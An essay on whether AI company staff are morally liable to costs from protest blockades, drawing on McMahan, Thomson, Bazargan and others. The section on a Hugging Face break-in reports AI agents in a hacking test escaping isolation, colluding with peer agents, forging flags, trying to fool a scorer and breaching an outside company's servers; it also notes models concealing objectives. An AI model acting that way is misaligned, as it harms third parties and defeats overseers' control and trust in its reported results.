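# Moral liability of AI company employees and executives to bear protest costs

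## What moral liability means and why protests at AI offices raise it

Philosophers of self-defence and war developed the idea of moral liability to discuss attackers and soldiers. A person is morally liable to a cost when imposing it on them would not wrong them, usually because of something they have done. Some protests take place at the offices of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. These protests raise the question of whether the people who work there are liable to much milder costs, such as a locked door or a lost afternoon.

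### Three protests

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area, put a chain on the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, locked it and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the official account of what came next. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, the police cited them, and the chain came off the door. (A jury later convicted one of them.)

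The offer of the sidewalk helps in judging the protest because Stop AI's members could have said anything they wanted from there, but they could not have kept the door shut. A blockade physically obstructs entry to a building, or use of it, without an attack on anyone. The obstruction, much more than the speech, takes something from other people and so needs a justification.

This blockade may have disrupted little, since OpenAI's offices were closed that day, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Still, before fastening the chain, Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter claimed "a right to protect our own lives" and a right to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat. That is a claim of self-defence, so it is fair to test it against the philosophy of self-defence.

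According to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, the group demanded that OpenAI shut down and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Some protesters also wanted further investigation into the death of a former OpenAI employee, which the county medical examiner had ruled a suicide.

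The second protest was about different threats. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 10 August 2026 more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office. They stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The organisers, the Sunrise Movement (a climate group) and QuitGPT (an anti-AI group), demanded that politicians "Dump Big Tech". One student organiser spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections bought by technology companies. Liability always depends on a particular threat, so an argument about bought elections will apply to different people (lobbyists, say) than an argument about human extinction.

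On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people rallied outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. Dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway from about noon, and private security could not persuade them to leave (The San Francisco Focal, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026). By 2:30 p.m., at least four were in handcuffs for blocking the doors to the lobby (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). Some protesters wanted Anthropic and its competitors to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and build its own successor (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). Others wanted lawmakers to regulate the whole industry.

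In all three cases, protesters addressed at least some of their demands to government, but they obstructed a company's premises and anyone who needed to use the entrance. Someone who blocks one person's way to influence another owes the first person a justification. One possible justification is that the people inside the company no longer have a valid complaint about being blocked.

### One attacker, one victim

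The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) opens with a case in which Attacker, jealous of Victim's success, is trying to kill him, and Victim can save his own life only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists agrees that Victim may throw it. The number of lives saved cannot explain why, because one person dies either way. The usual explanation is that Attacker, in these circumstances, has no right not to be killed. He therefore has no standing to complain and no claim to compensation afterwards, and he may not fight back against Victim's defence.

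Many philosophers say that Attacker has forfeited a right, meaning that he has lost that particular right through his own conduct while keeping his others. Some prefer to say that he never had a right that extended this far. Victor Tadros has suggested more broadly that people are liable to any cost they have a duty to bear, such as taxes. Forfeiture fits the protesters' accusation best, since they point to what the companies are doing. It is also narrow. An engineer who had forfeited the claim to walk through a door unhindered on one morning would keep every right against being shoved, threatened or confronted by a stranger waiting outside her home. Anyone who calls a person "liable" therefore needs to specify what the person is liable to and which threat this would avert.

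Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with this one.

Courts decide legal liability, which is separate from moral liability. The verdict against the OpenAI protester establishes that she broke California law, but it does not settle whether any employee had a moral complaint against her. A company's staff may also be morally liable without breaking any law, if lawful work can unjustly endanger people.

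Punishment responds to a past wrong, and on most accounts the wrongdoer must deserve it. Defence instead aims to avert a threat. In *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2011) imagines a case in which harming someone would do nothing to avert the threat. There still seems to be a reason to harm the person if they deserve it, but none if the case for harming them was purely defensive. McMahan adds that people can be liable without being culpable (blameworthy), for instance when they permissibly took a risk that turned out badly for someone else.

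John Gardner and François Tanguay-Renaud argue for giving desert a smaller role. They propose that a person's desert removes an objection to harming them but gives nobody a reason to do it, so the reason must come from elsewhere, such as defence. McMahan replies that a rule permitting intentional harm only to the deserving would forbid harming an innocent person even to prevent something far worse, and would forbid harming someone who had freely agreed to it. That reply looks decisive against the rule as stated, although Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud sometimes write as if they meant a less strict rule. McMahan also objects that the rule would stop courts from making blameless people pay for damage they caused. This objection is weaker, because Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud can answer that a court intends the compensation and merely foresees the loss to the person who pays.

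The San Francisco Focal reported that one of the people in Anthropic's doorway called it a crime scene. Liability is the right idea to examine if that means something dangerous is going on inside and somebody should interrupt it, but it offers no support if the claim is that the staff should suffer for what they have done.

Liability also differs from consent. A boxer waives a right by agreeing to the fight, whereas Attacker is liable without having agreed to anything. Employees don't agree to protesters locking the door by signing a contract with an AI company, but the argument from liability does not require their agreement.

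The remaining justification for harming someone is that it is the lesser evil. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. If the bystander may divert it, that is because five deaths are so much worse than one. The workman has done nothing to lose his right to life, so he still has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why the good achieved must be substantially greater than the harm, and why many people think that those harmed in this way are due compensation. In a blockade, the contrast with liability might be between an executive who directs dangerous work and a cleaner who loses a shift because the door is chained. The executive may have no complaint, but the cleaner has one even if the blockade is justified, and the protesters would owe her compensation.

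### From soldiers and civilians to individuals

For a long time, just war theory sorted people by group. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), its best-known modern statement, holds that soldiers on both sides may kill one another whichever side is in the right, and that nobody may intentionally attack civilians. In this tradition "innocent" means roughly "currently harmless", so soldiers lose their immunity from attack by posing a danger to others.

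McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, argues against that scheme. An army at its home bases, unmobilised and with no plans for war, threatens nobody, so the tradition's own test does not justify a surprise attack on its soldiers. McMahan also argues that people do not lose their rights merely by posing a danger. Walzer accepts that a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun cannot plead self-defence, and McMahan asks why soldiers in an unjust war should be able to. Walzer answers that states conscript, deceive and pressure their soldiers. McMahan replies that such pressures may excuse a soldier for fighting but cannot make the fighting permissible.

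His most telling case is a piece of science fiction. A villain implants a device in a kidnapped woman's brain, and the device forces her to hunt you down. The villain is now bedridden, dependent on a respirator and unable to call her off. You can survive by shooting her, or by escaping in a car whose only available battery is the one powering the respirator. She is the one threatening you, yet most people will feel that if one of them must die, it should be the villain, who threatens nobody any longer but is responsible for the danger. McMahan concludes that the basis of liability is moral responsibility for an unjust threat, that is, a prospect of harm to people who have a right not to suffer it and have not lost that right. (Rival theories ask for more than responsibility, or for less.)

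If liability depends on responsibility, a civilian job does not guarantee immunity. McMahan gives the example of the United Fruit Company, whose executives persuaded the Eisenhower administration in 1954 to organise a coup against the elected government of Guatemala. The new regime gave back land that the old one had nationalised. McMahan judges that the executives were at least as responsible for the killing as the soldiers who carried it out, and therefore liable to attack.

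McMahan was writing about lethal force in war. He did not apply his argument to AI companies, and nothing in it justifies violence against anyone who works for one. But his method can be applied to their employees. He began with a theory of individual self-defence and extended it to war, so applying it to civil life brings it closer to its original subject. On this method, being an OpenAI employee, like being a civilian, neither makes someone liable nor exempts them. Liability depends on what the person does, what that contributes to the danger, and what they could have known.

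The test may make nearly everybody liable. In a country fighting an unjust war, many voters and perhaps all taxpayers bear some responsibility, and so might an AI company's customers and shareholders. Part of McMahan's response is that responsibility comes in degrees, and that the less responsible people are, the stricter the limits on harming them. He argues that in the 1991 war against Iraq, coalition forces may have had to accept greater risks to spare frightened conscripts than to spare the well-paid volunteers of the Republican Guard. Others think the whole approach is a mistake. Seth Lazar finds its implications for war disturbing, and thinks conclusions close to Walzer's can rest on better foundations. But much of the discomfort comes from the thought of killing civilians, so it has less force when a protest keeps people out of their office for an afternoon.

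### The limits on imposing a cost

There is a limit to what may be done even to a person who is liable. If the only way to stop someone from slapping you is to kill her, you must put up with the slap. Narrow proportionality limits the burden that anyone may impose on a liable person. Wide proportionality limits the burden that may fall on people who are not liable, and it is far stricter. If Victim's grenade would also injure a passer-by, the good it does must considerably exceed that injury. A chained door usually raises both questions, because it stops everyone who uses the entrance, whether or not they are liable.

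Necessity requires that no less harmful means would avert the threat as effectively. The comparison depends on how likely each option is to work. Killing an attacker probably meets this requirement if it gives a 90% chance of survival and breaking his arm gives 10%, but perhaps not if breaking his arm gives 70%.

Prospect of success is the chance that imposing the cost will avert or reduce the threat. Someone who has already swallowed a fatal dose of poison cannot justify killing the poisoner as self-defense, because it would not save him.

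Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be liable to unnecessary harm. McMahan thinks not, so needless harm wrongs even a culpable attacker. On the standard opposing view, necessity is a separate constraint, so needless harm to such an attacker is impermissible but does not wrong him. The two views therefore differ on whether a blockade wrongs an otherwise liable executive if it locks her out to no purpose.

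### The order of questions

*Duty and Liability* (2012) lists conditions that McMahan sets for liability to attack: the threat would wrongfully harm someone, the person is responsible for creating it, and killing them is both necessary and proportionate. A blockade needs a longer list. Many people share an office building, informed people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the protesters hold no public authority. Someone judging a blockade would have to ask, in this order:

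1. Do AI companies impose an unjust threat at all? If they do not, nobody is liable to anything on that account.
2. What makes a person liable for such a threat: causing it, being responsible for it, or being to blame for it?
3. What does each person in the building contribute?
4. How far is each to blame, given what they knew, should have known and could have done?
5. Which of the company's activities and premises may protesters disrupt?
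6. How much may a liable person have to bear, and how much may fall on everyone else?
7. Will the disruption reduce the danger, and would something milder do as well?
8. May private citizens be the ones to impose the cost?

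## Deciding whether AI companies impose an unjust threat

If AI companies endanger nobody, or only in ways that nobody has a right to object to, then no one in their offices is liable to a blockade and the other questions lapse. So the protesters need an argument about the companies' work before they need one about its staff. It runs roughly like this:

1. Building frontier AI creates a risk of catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.
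2. The people at risk have not consented to it.
3. The expected benefits do not justify the risk.
4. Exposing people to such a risk, without their consent or an adequate justification, violates their rights.

It would follow that the companies impose an unjust threat. The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

### What the companies have said about catastrophe

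Protesters often quote the companies themselves. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the protester on trial cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". But a worst case can be extremely unlikely, so the remark alone gives no reason to think the risk is large.

Anthropic put its warnings in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence, in which Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic is therefore reporting a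 conditional concern rather than predicting a disaster.

The wording of Anthropic's share prospectus is a poor guide to the size of the risk, because the company was under pressure both to disclose risks and to play them down. The law requires companies to tell investors about risks, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, and a company has good reason to list too many rather than too few. But Anthropic was also trying to sell shares, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to look like a normal company.

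Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more specific, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). There is no accepted method for calculating such a number, and Amodei's covers AI in general rather than Anthropic's share of the danger. But even if the low end of his estimate is a thousand times too high, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The first premise requires only that the probability be more than fanciful.

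The filing's passages about how Anthropic works are more useful than those about extinction, because Anthropic has direct knowledge of its own work, while its executives are guessing about extinction like everyone else. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. They have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also says that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop the safety measures to match (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

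### The break-in at Hugging Face

There is also evidence from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI put tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, through a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit in that way.

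METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to OpenAI to investigate what happened next. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to forge the flags. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a forgery, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They used credentials that one agent had found exposed on the internet, and by the second day they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the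 attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers".

OpenAI had already had a warning a few days earlier, when agents caused an outage in the same internal system. It investigated, fixed a vulnerability and wiped the system, but agents were messaging one another again within about a day of the restart.

This partly supports the first premise. Capable agents ignored the limits of their task, cooperated on a scale that nobody had planned and broke into an outside company. But they were pursuing a test score, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done something much worse in other circumstances. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that might have stopped the rest. METR also had to leave much of the reading to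 other AI agents, which made mistakes and may have judged the behavior too charitably.

This was not an isolated incident. Anthropic disclosed that four of its own models had gained access to real outside systems during tests, although Mills reports that the company found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Small losses of control are therefore well established. Extinction would also require more powerful systems, a readiness to do far graver harm, and safeguards that fail when it matters most. The July incident makes such a failure of safeguards easier to believe, but nobody can derive a probability of extinction from it.

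The break-in at Hugging Face establishes a smaller unjust threat than extinction without any speculation, because Hugging Face had a right that OpenAI's agents not break into its servers. Liability depends on a particular threat, so somebody at OpenAI could be liable because of future break-ins even if the fear of extinction is groundless. That person would be liable only to costs that help to prevent break-ins, which is much less than Stop AI wants.

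### Consent

The second premise seems true. People who have never used a chatbot would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and nobody has asked them to accept that risk. Chatbot users have accepted a product's terms, but that is hardly consent to a chance of being killed.

A defender of the companies could reply that governments consent on their citizens' behalf, since the work is lawful and legislatures could restrict it. This has some force where a legislature has studied the danger and decided to allow it. But a legislature that has not yet considered a new technology has not approved it, and the American government cannot consent for people in Peru.

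The fact that people have not consented to the risks AI companies impose on them does not by itself make those risks unjust. Pedestrians do not consent to the risk from each passing car, and nobody could drive if every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it. But without consent, the companies need another justification for imposing the risks.

### Whether the benefits justify the risk

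AI companies can offer a justification for the risks they impose. Anthropic says that AI, "if managed well", could greatly speed up science and economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. As a public benefit corporation, it must by law balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues for facing the risks but rejects the idea that doom is inevitable. The companies can add that the technology is safer with a careful developer than with a careless rival, though that argument concerns what each company contributes to the risk.

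The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like playing Russian roulette. Everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. His models, which count only the interests of existing people, suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In a note to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that a full judgement would have to include other important factors.

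An online commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that the surgery analogy leaves out what the patient wants. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and a calculation of healthy years doesn't include those wishes. I think this objection can be made stronger.

A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking her wrongs her, even if the operation was a good bet. Similarly, even if Bostrom is right that the gamble is worth taking, the companies may still have no right to take it for everyone.

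Bostrom's defenders can fairly reply that the risks of developing advanced AI can't be limited to the people who accept them, and that some of those people will die waiting if everyone else must agree first. That is a good reason not to give each person a veto. It is also a reason to want a fair public decision, and a company's decision to go ahead doesn't meet that standard.

To justify the risk, the benefits must also depend on taking it. If slower and more careful work would bring the same cures some years later, only the gain from speed can justify the extra danger. This makes the third premise much easier to defend as an objection to the present pace of development than as an objection to building advanced AI at all. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, so it has to defend the harder version.

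### Driving, reckless experiments and Russian roulette

The fourth premise is that a risk can violate someone's rights. In a case from Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Adam is unhurt, but on several plausible accounts Beth has wronged him. Some philosophers also hold that the risk itself harmed Adam. The protesters do not need that stronger claim, because a person can violate a right without leaving anyone worse off, as a trespasser does by walking through an empty house without disturbing anything.

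A careful driver also puts Adam at some risk, but few people think she wrongs him by driving. The chance of an accident is tiny, and nearly everyone gains from living where people may drive. Jonathan Quong, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, concludes that we have no right to have others refrain from prudent driving. AI companies can point to a similar, widely shared benefit. But drivers carry insurance to compensate the people they injure. An extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and Anthropic warns, as Nolan reports, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

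Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, proposes to call an activity foreseeably risk-imposing if people may engage in it only when they observe certain duties of care. Driving, for example, is permissible only with care. Building advanced AI also fits this definition by Anthropic's own account, since the danger Anthropic describes arises when safeguards are missing. The dispute is then about whether AI companies take enough care.

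A virologist who works on a lethal virus in a laboratory with a faulty air filter wrongs her neighbours, even if she hopes to develop a vaccine and nothing escapes, because she could have repaired the filter first. Of the possible comparisons, this one best supports the protesters. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have circumvented them, and OpenAI restarted its tests after a repair that did not hold. OpenAI did stop to make the repair, however, and later let outsiders examine what had happened. A virologist who did that would be less reckless than one who ignored the filter, but her neighbours could reasonably ask her to keep the laboratory shut until she knew that the repair worked.

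Russian roulette is worse than either. Someone who loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger imposes a risk of about 17% for no good reason. That figure falls within Amodei's range, which partly explains the comparison's appeal. But the companies have a serious purpose, and Amodei's range does not describe a single act by a single company.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, said outside San Francisco City Hall, shortly before the Stop AI protester was due in court, that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and that the public is told to lie down and take it. The comparison is right that the people in danger did not agree to it and cannot avoid it, but it misleads in other respects. A gunman uses the threat of death to get what he wants, whereas the companies would gain nothing from a catastrophe,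 which would kill their own staff too. A gunman can also kill at once and at will, while the danger from AI is uncertain and not immediate. Taken literally, the comparison would also justify far too much, since most people think that you may kill a gunman to save your life. Krueger called only for non-violent action. A former Anthropic researcher who joined the November protest gave a more accurate description, quoted by KQED, when he said that AI leaders are "gambling with our lives".

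### If the catastrophe was never going to happen

Gambles are hard to judge because some of them turn out well. Philosophers distinguish fact-relative judgements of an act, which depend on how things really are, from evidence-relative judgements, which depend on what the available evidence supports. The two can differ. In a standard example, a careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control through no fault of her own and is about to kill a pedestrian. Her decision to drive was permissible relative to her evidence but impermissible relative to the facts. The reverse is true of the roulette player whose hammer falls on an empty chamber, because he was never going to kill anyone but had no way of knowing that.

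Suppose people in 2060 can see that the AI of 2026 was never going to cause a catastrophe. Was anyone at Anthropic liable to a blockade meant to prevent one?

If liability depends on the facts, people who work for a harmless company are not liable to bear protest costs, even if protesters have good evidence that the company is dangerous. The protesters would resemble the homeowner in another of the encyclopedia's cases. She has heard that a murderer is on the loose, and she aims her gun at his innocent twin, who has come to the door to use the phone. Her mistake is reasonable, but the twin has lost none of his rights. Protesters who reasonably but mistakenly blocked a harmless company might likewise deserve no blame, but they would have wronged the people they kept out and might owe them an apology or more.

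If imposing an unjustified risk is a wrong in itself, AI companies can pose an unjust threat even if no harm would have followed. Suppose a friend takes Beth's car keys because her driving would endanger other people. Beth would in fact have got home safely, but it would be odd for her to complain the next morning that she had been wronged. She had no right to impose that danger, and losing her keys for a night is a small burden to bear to prevent it.

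The second answer is more convincing when the harm imposed is small. It would be monstrous to kill Beth to prevent a slight chance of an accident, and for a harm that grave, it matters greatly whether she really would have hit someone. Taking her keys requires much less justification. A blockade that takes up someone's afternoon is more like taking Beth's keys than killing her, so the protesters do not have to prove that a catastrophe was coming. These cases involve cars and guns, though, so applying them to an office blockade is a further step.

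If the evidence did not support a serious and unjustified risk, the staff were not liable on either view, however sincerely the protesters feared one. It also matters whose evidence counts, because the companies can study models that outsiders never see, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's account of the July attack. The evidence inside a company may therefore be better or worse than the protesters suppose.

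Hindsight may not show whether AI companies imposed an unjust threat either. If no catastrophe comes, the danger may have been imaginary, safeguards may have worked, or governments may have stepped in. Similarly, a person's survival doesn't show that he was never attacked, since he may have stopped his attacker.

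## Choosing a standard for when a person becomes liable

Someone who works at an AI company that imposes an unjust threat is liable only if something connects them personally to that threat, and philosophers disagree about what. Some think causing the threat is enough. Others think the person must also be responsible for it, or be to blame for it, or have failed to respect somebody's rights.

The choice of standard matters most for people who have tried to behave well. An engineer who helps train frontier models might follow the safety rules, read the company's critics, report problems when she finds them, and conclude on good evidence that her work is safe. If she is mistaken, and her work will help cause the deaths of people who have done nothing to lose their right to life, the standard determines whether she has a complaint when protesters make her lose a morning.

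Philosophers developed the main theories of liability using examples of drivers, gunmen and falling picnickers, and did not discuss AI staff in those arguments. Any judgment about an AI company's engineer therefore extends a theory beyond the cases its author considered.

### The falling man

In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that a person can lose the right not to be killed without being at fault, and even without acting. She begins with a driver who hates you and chases you around a meadow in his truck. You have an anti-tank gun, and you may blow up the truck if nothing milder will stop him. In a second version, the driver is blameless because a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks you may still fire.

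In her third case nobody attacks you at all. A villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above the deck where you are lying. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die. You can save yourself by shifting an awning, which will send him down to the road instead. Thomson thinks you may do that too, although the man is merely falling. Her argument is the same in all three cases:

1. You have a right that he not kill you.
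2. If he kills you, he will violate that right.
3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. So he has no right that you not kill him.

Most people who resist this argument resist the second step. Thomson defends it by pointing out that the drugged driver has no right to run you down, so you have a claim that he not do it, and he acts against that claim if he does. The drug completely excuses him, but it doesn't give him a right to run you down. She thinks the same holds for the falling man.

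Critics reply that a falling stone has no right to kill you either, yet nobody thinks stones violate rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests applying the argument only to moral agents, who can fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone forgets a lunch he promised to attend. Helen Frowe's objection is harder to answer. A person who maliciously blocks your escape from a fire is surely liable, so blocking an exit can violate your rights. If neither fault nor choice matters, someone who blocks it innocently should also be liable, but Thomson denies that.

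On Thomson's theory, if the engineer's work will violate people's right to life, she has no right against the force needed to stop it, even if she acts in good faith. But Thomson leaves open what follows when the harm is only probable, which is how it looks to anyone outside an AI company.

### The conscientious driver

Michael Otsuka and Jeff McMahan think that the falling man is not liable. Otsuka argues that he is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is, so if you may not kill a bystander to save yourself, you may not kill him. They hold that a person is liable only if she is morally responsible for an unjust threat. For Otsuka, that means she is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows that they are dangerous.

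A person can be liable without being to blame. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) uses the case of a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control and threatens a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car with him inside. McMahan argues that the driver is liable because he chose to set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. The pedestrian could have stayed at home too, but she exposed nobody else to a comparable danger. McMahan admits that this difference is slight, but thinks it is enough to settle which of them should bear a cost that they cannot divide. If they could divide it, so that each was injured and neither died, the pedestrian might have to accept a share.

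Suppose instead that a villain has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb beside you. The man is about to kill you by a free and voluntary act, but McMahan thinks he is not liable, because phoning is not the kind of activity that puts other people at risk. The objection is that the two cases differ only in degree. A rigged phone is much less likely than a car crash but still possible, and it seems strange that so small a difference in probability should decide whether someone may be killed.

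The engineer is more like the driver than the man with the phone. Anthropic warned its investors about catastrophic risks, and she has read the critics, so she cannot say that nobody could have foreseen danger in this type of work. Doing the work to help cure diseases may not exempt her. McMahan considers a similar defence for an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident, and concludes that he seems to be liable too. If a good purpose exempted him, it is hard to see why it would not also exempt a parent driving a child to the doctor, or a philosopher driving to give a talk. McMahan does exempt people whose conduct is justified on the actual facts, but an engineer who is wrong about the danger cannot assume that hers is.

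McMahan imagines two careful drivers, one of whom loses control and veers towards the other. Both took the same risk by driving, but he thinks that only the one who now threatens the other is liable. If he is right, taking a reasonable risk makes someone liable only if it is going to cause harm. The engineer is then liable only because her work will in fact help to kill people, and an equally careful colleague whose work will turn out to be harmless is not liable. This is a problem for protesters, because they cannot tell the two apart.

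### How much a blameless person can owe

Seth Lazar objects that doing something mildly risky and having bizarre bad luck is too slight a reason to lose the right to life. Saba Bazargan (now Bazargan-Forward) tries to answer this objection while keeping responsibility as the standard. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) calls someone like the driver a minimally responsible threatener, a person who bears some responsibility for a wrongful threat but is not to blame for it. The engineer is one because she chose work that endangers others and acted reasonably on her evidence. The term also covers people who act under duress and people whose impaired judgement makes it extremely hard for them to see what is right.

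The problem is explaining how a person can lose a right by doing only what morality allowed given her evidence. Under what Bazargan calls the Simple Account, any degree of responsibility for a lethal threat can make her liable to lethal force if nothing less will stop her. Bazargan finds this draconian and proposes a Complex Account, under which a person who bears *n* percent of the responsibility for an unjust harm is liable to at most *n* percent of that harm. If a death counts as 100 units of harm, a driver who is 20% responsible for it is liable to at most 20 units, perhaps a serious injury. Nobody can measure responsibility that precisely, so the formula is more useful for showing how the limit rises with responsibility than for calculating it.

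Bazargan still argues that the pedestrian may save herself, imposing the rest of the harm as the lesser evil, because it is better to kill someone who is liable to a substantial harm than to let him kill someone who is liable to nothing. This part of his answer is less convincing. With these numbers, she would impose 80 units of harm beyond the driver's liability to prevent 100, and a lesser-evil justification normally needs a much wider margin. The problem does not arise when the harm is well below the most that a person is liable to bear, as a lost morning would be for almost anyone who shares responsibility for a death.

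### Whether liability requires blame

Kimberly Ferzan argues that only culpable people are liable to defensive force. In a passage that Bazargan quotes, she writes that the driver "behaves in a cautious and admirable way", and it seems unfair to hold that against him. On this view, the engineer would not be liable to anything, although a colleague who ignored the same warnings out of ambition might be.

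An advantage of Ferzan's account is that it explains cases with no real threat. Suppose a villain points a gun at you and starts to squeeze the trigger, and neither of you knows that the gun is empty. Most people think you may shoot him, and McMahan agrees that he would seem to have little ground for complaint. But McMahan worries that if an attempt is enough to make someone liable, then perhaps it is also enough that he would kill you if he could, or that he tried to kill somebody else a year ago.

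The driver and the falling man are the hard cases for Ferzan, because many people think you may defend yourself against both. Some philosophers reply that each of us may give extra weight to our own life, so the pedestrian may save herself even though the driver is not liable. But the driver could then fight back for the same reason. Protesters who relied on this kind of permission could not say the engineer had lost her right to complain.

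In reply to Ferzan, Bazargan points out that blameless people can owe compensation, and asks why they should not also be liable to defensive costs. For example, an injured hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to bandage his wounds and call for help does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the window and the bandages. However, the hiker knowingly takes something from an identifiable person, whereas the careful engineer believes that she is taking nothing from anybody.

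Bazargan draws a closer comparison from Anglo-American law, which does not require a careful driver to compensate a pedestrian he injures. Bazargan thinks this is because everyone benefits from driving. But someone who does something the law treats as inherently dangerous, such as transporting volatile material, may have to pay for an accident even after taking every precaution. AI companies' own warnings make their work look more like transporting volatile material, though they would like the public to think of it as more like driving.

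Victor Tadros thinks that responsibility and blame are separate grounds of liability. A well-off person may keep a dog despite a tiny risk that it will attack a neighbour. If it does, the owner must bear some burden to protect the neighbour, even though he is not to blame, because that responsibility comes with keeping a dog. Blame also matters when two people are equally responsible. Suppose two women are about to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five people. One regrets his death and wants to save the five, while the other simply hates him. If you can stop them only by hurting one of them, Tadros thinks it should be the one who hates him.

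On Tadros's view, the careful engineer, like the dog owner, is probably liable to some costs, but to lower costs than a culpable colleague. Tadros exempts some people who take risks for the sake of the very person they endanger, and the engineer might claim this exemption because she took the risk for everyone's benefit. But his clearest example is someone who makes a significant sacrifice and remains much worse off than the person she is helping, and a well-paid job at an AI company is not much of a sacrifice.

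Tadros also points out that someone can be liable to a cost and still have a complaint about being the one to bear it. If protesters could have obstructed only the executives who overruled a safety warning, the engineer could fairly complain that they obstructed her instead.

### Mistakes about danger and mistakes about rights

Jonathan Quong thinks a person's liability depends on how she treats those she endangers. The homeowner who mistakes an innocent twin for his murderous brother acts reasonably, but Quong thinks she is liable because she treats the twin as if he lacked a right to life that he still has.

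Quong thinks that we have no right against others driving carefully, so the conscientious driver assumes nothing false about anyone's rights. He therefore keeps his own right to life even as his car veers toward the pedestrian. Quong thinks the pedestrian may still defend herself, because she may give her own life some priority.

What Quong's theory implies about the engineer depends on what she means by "safe":

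- She may think that her models could not seriously hurt anyone. That is a mistake about danger, so she is probably not liable.
- She may know that there is a real risk but think that nobody has a right against it, perhaps because the law permits it. If people do have such a right, she is liable.
- She may accept that people have a right against the risk but think that new medicines are important enough to override it. Even if she is wrong about that, she is not treating anyone as if they lacked the right, so again she is not liable.

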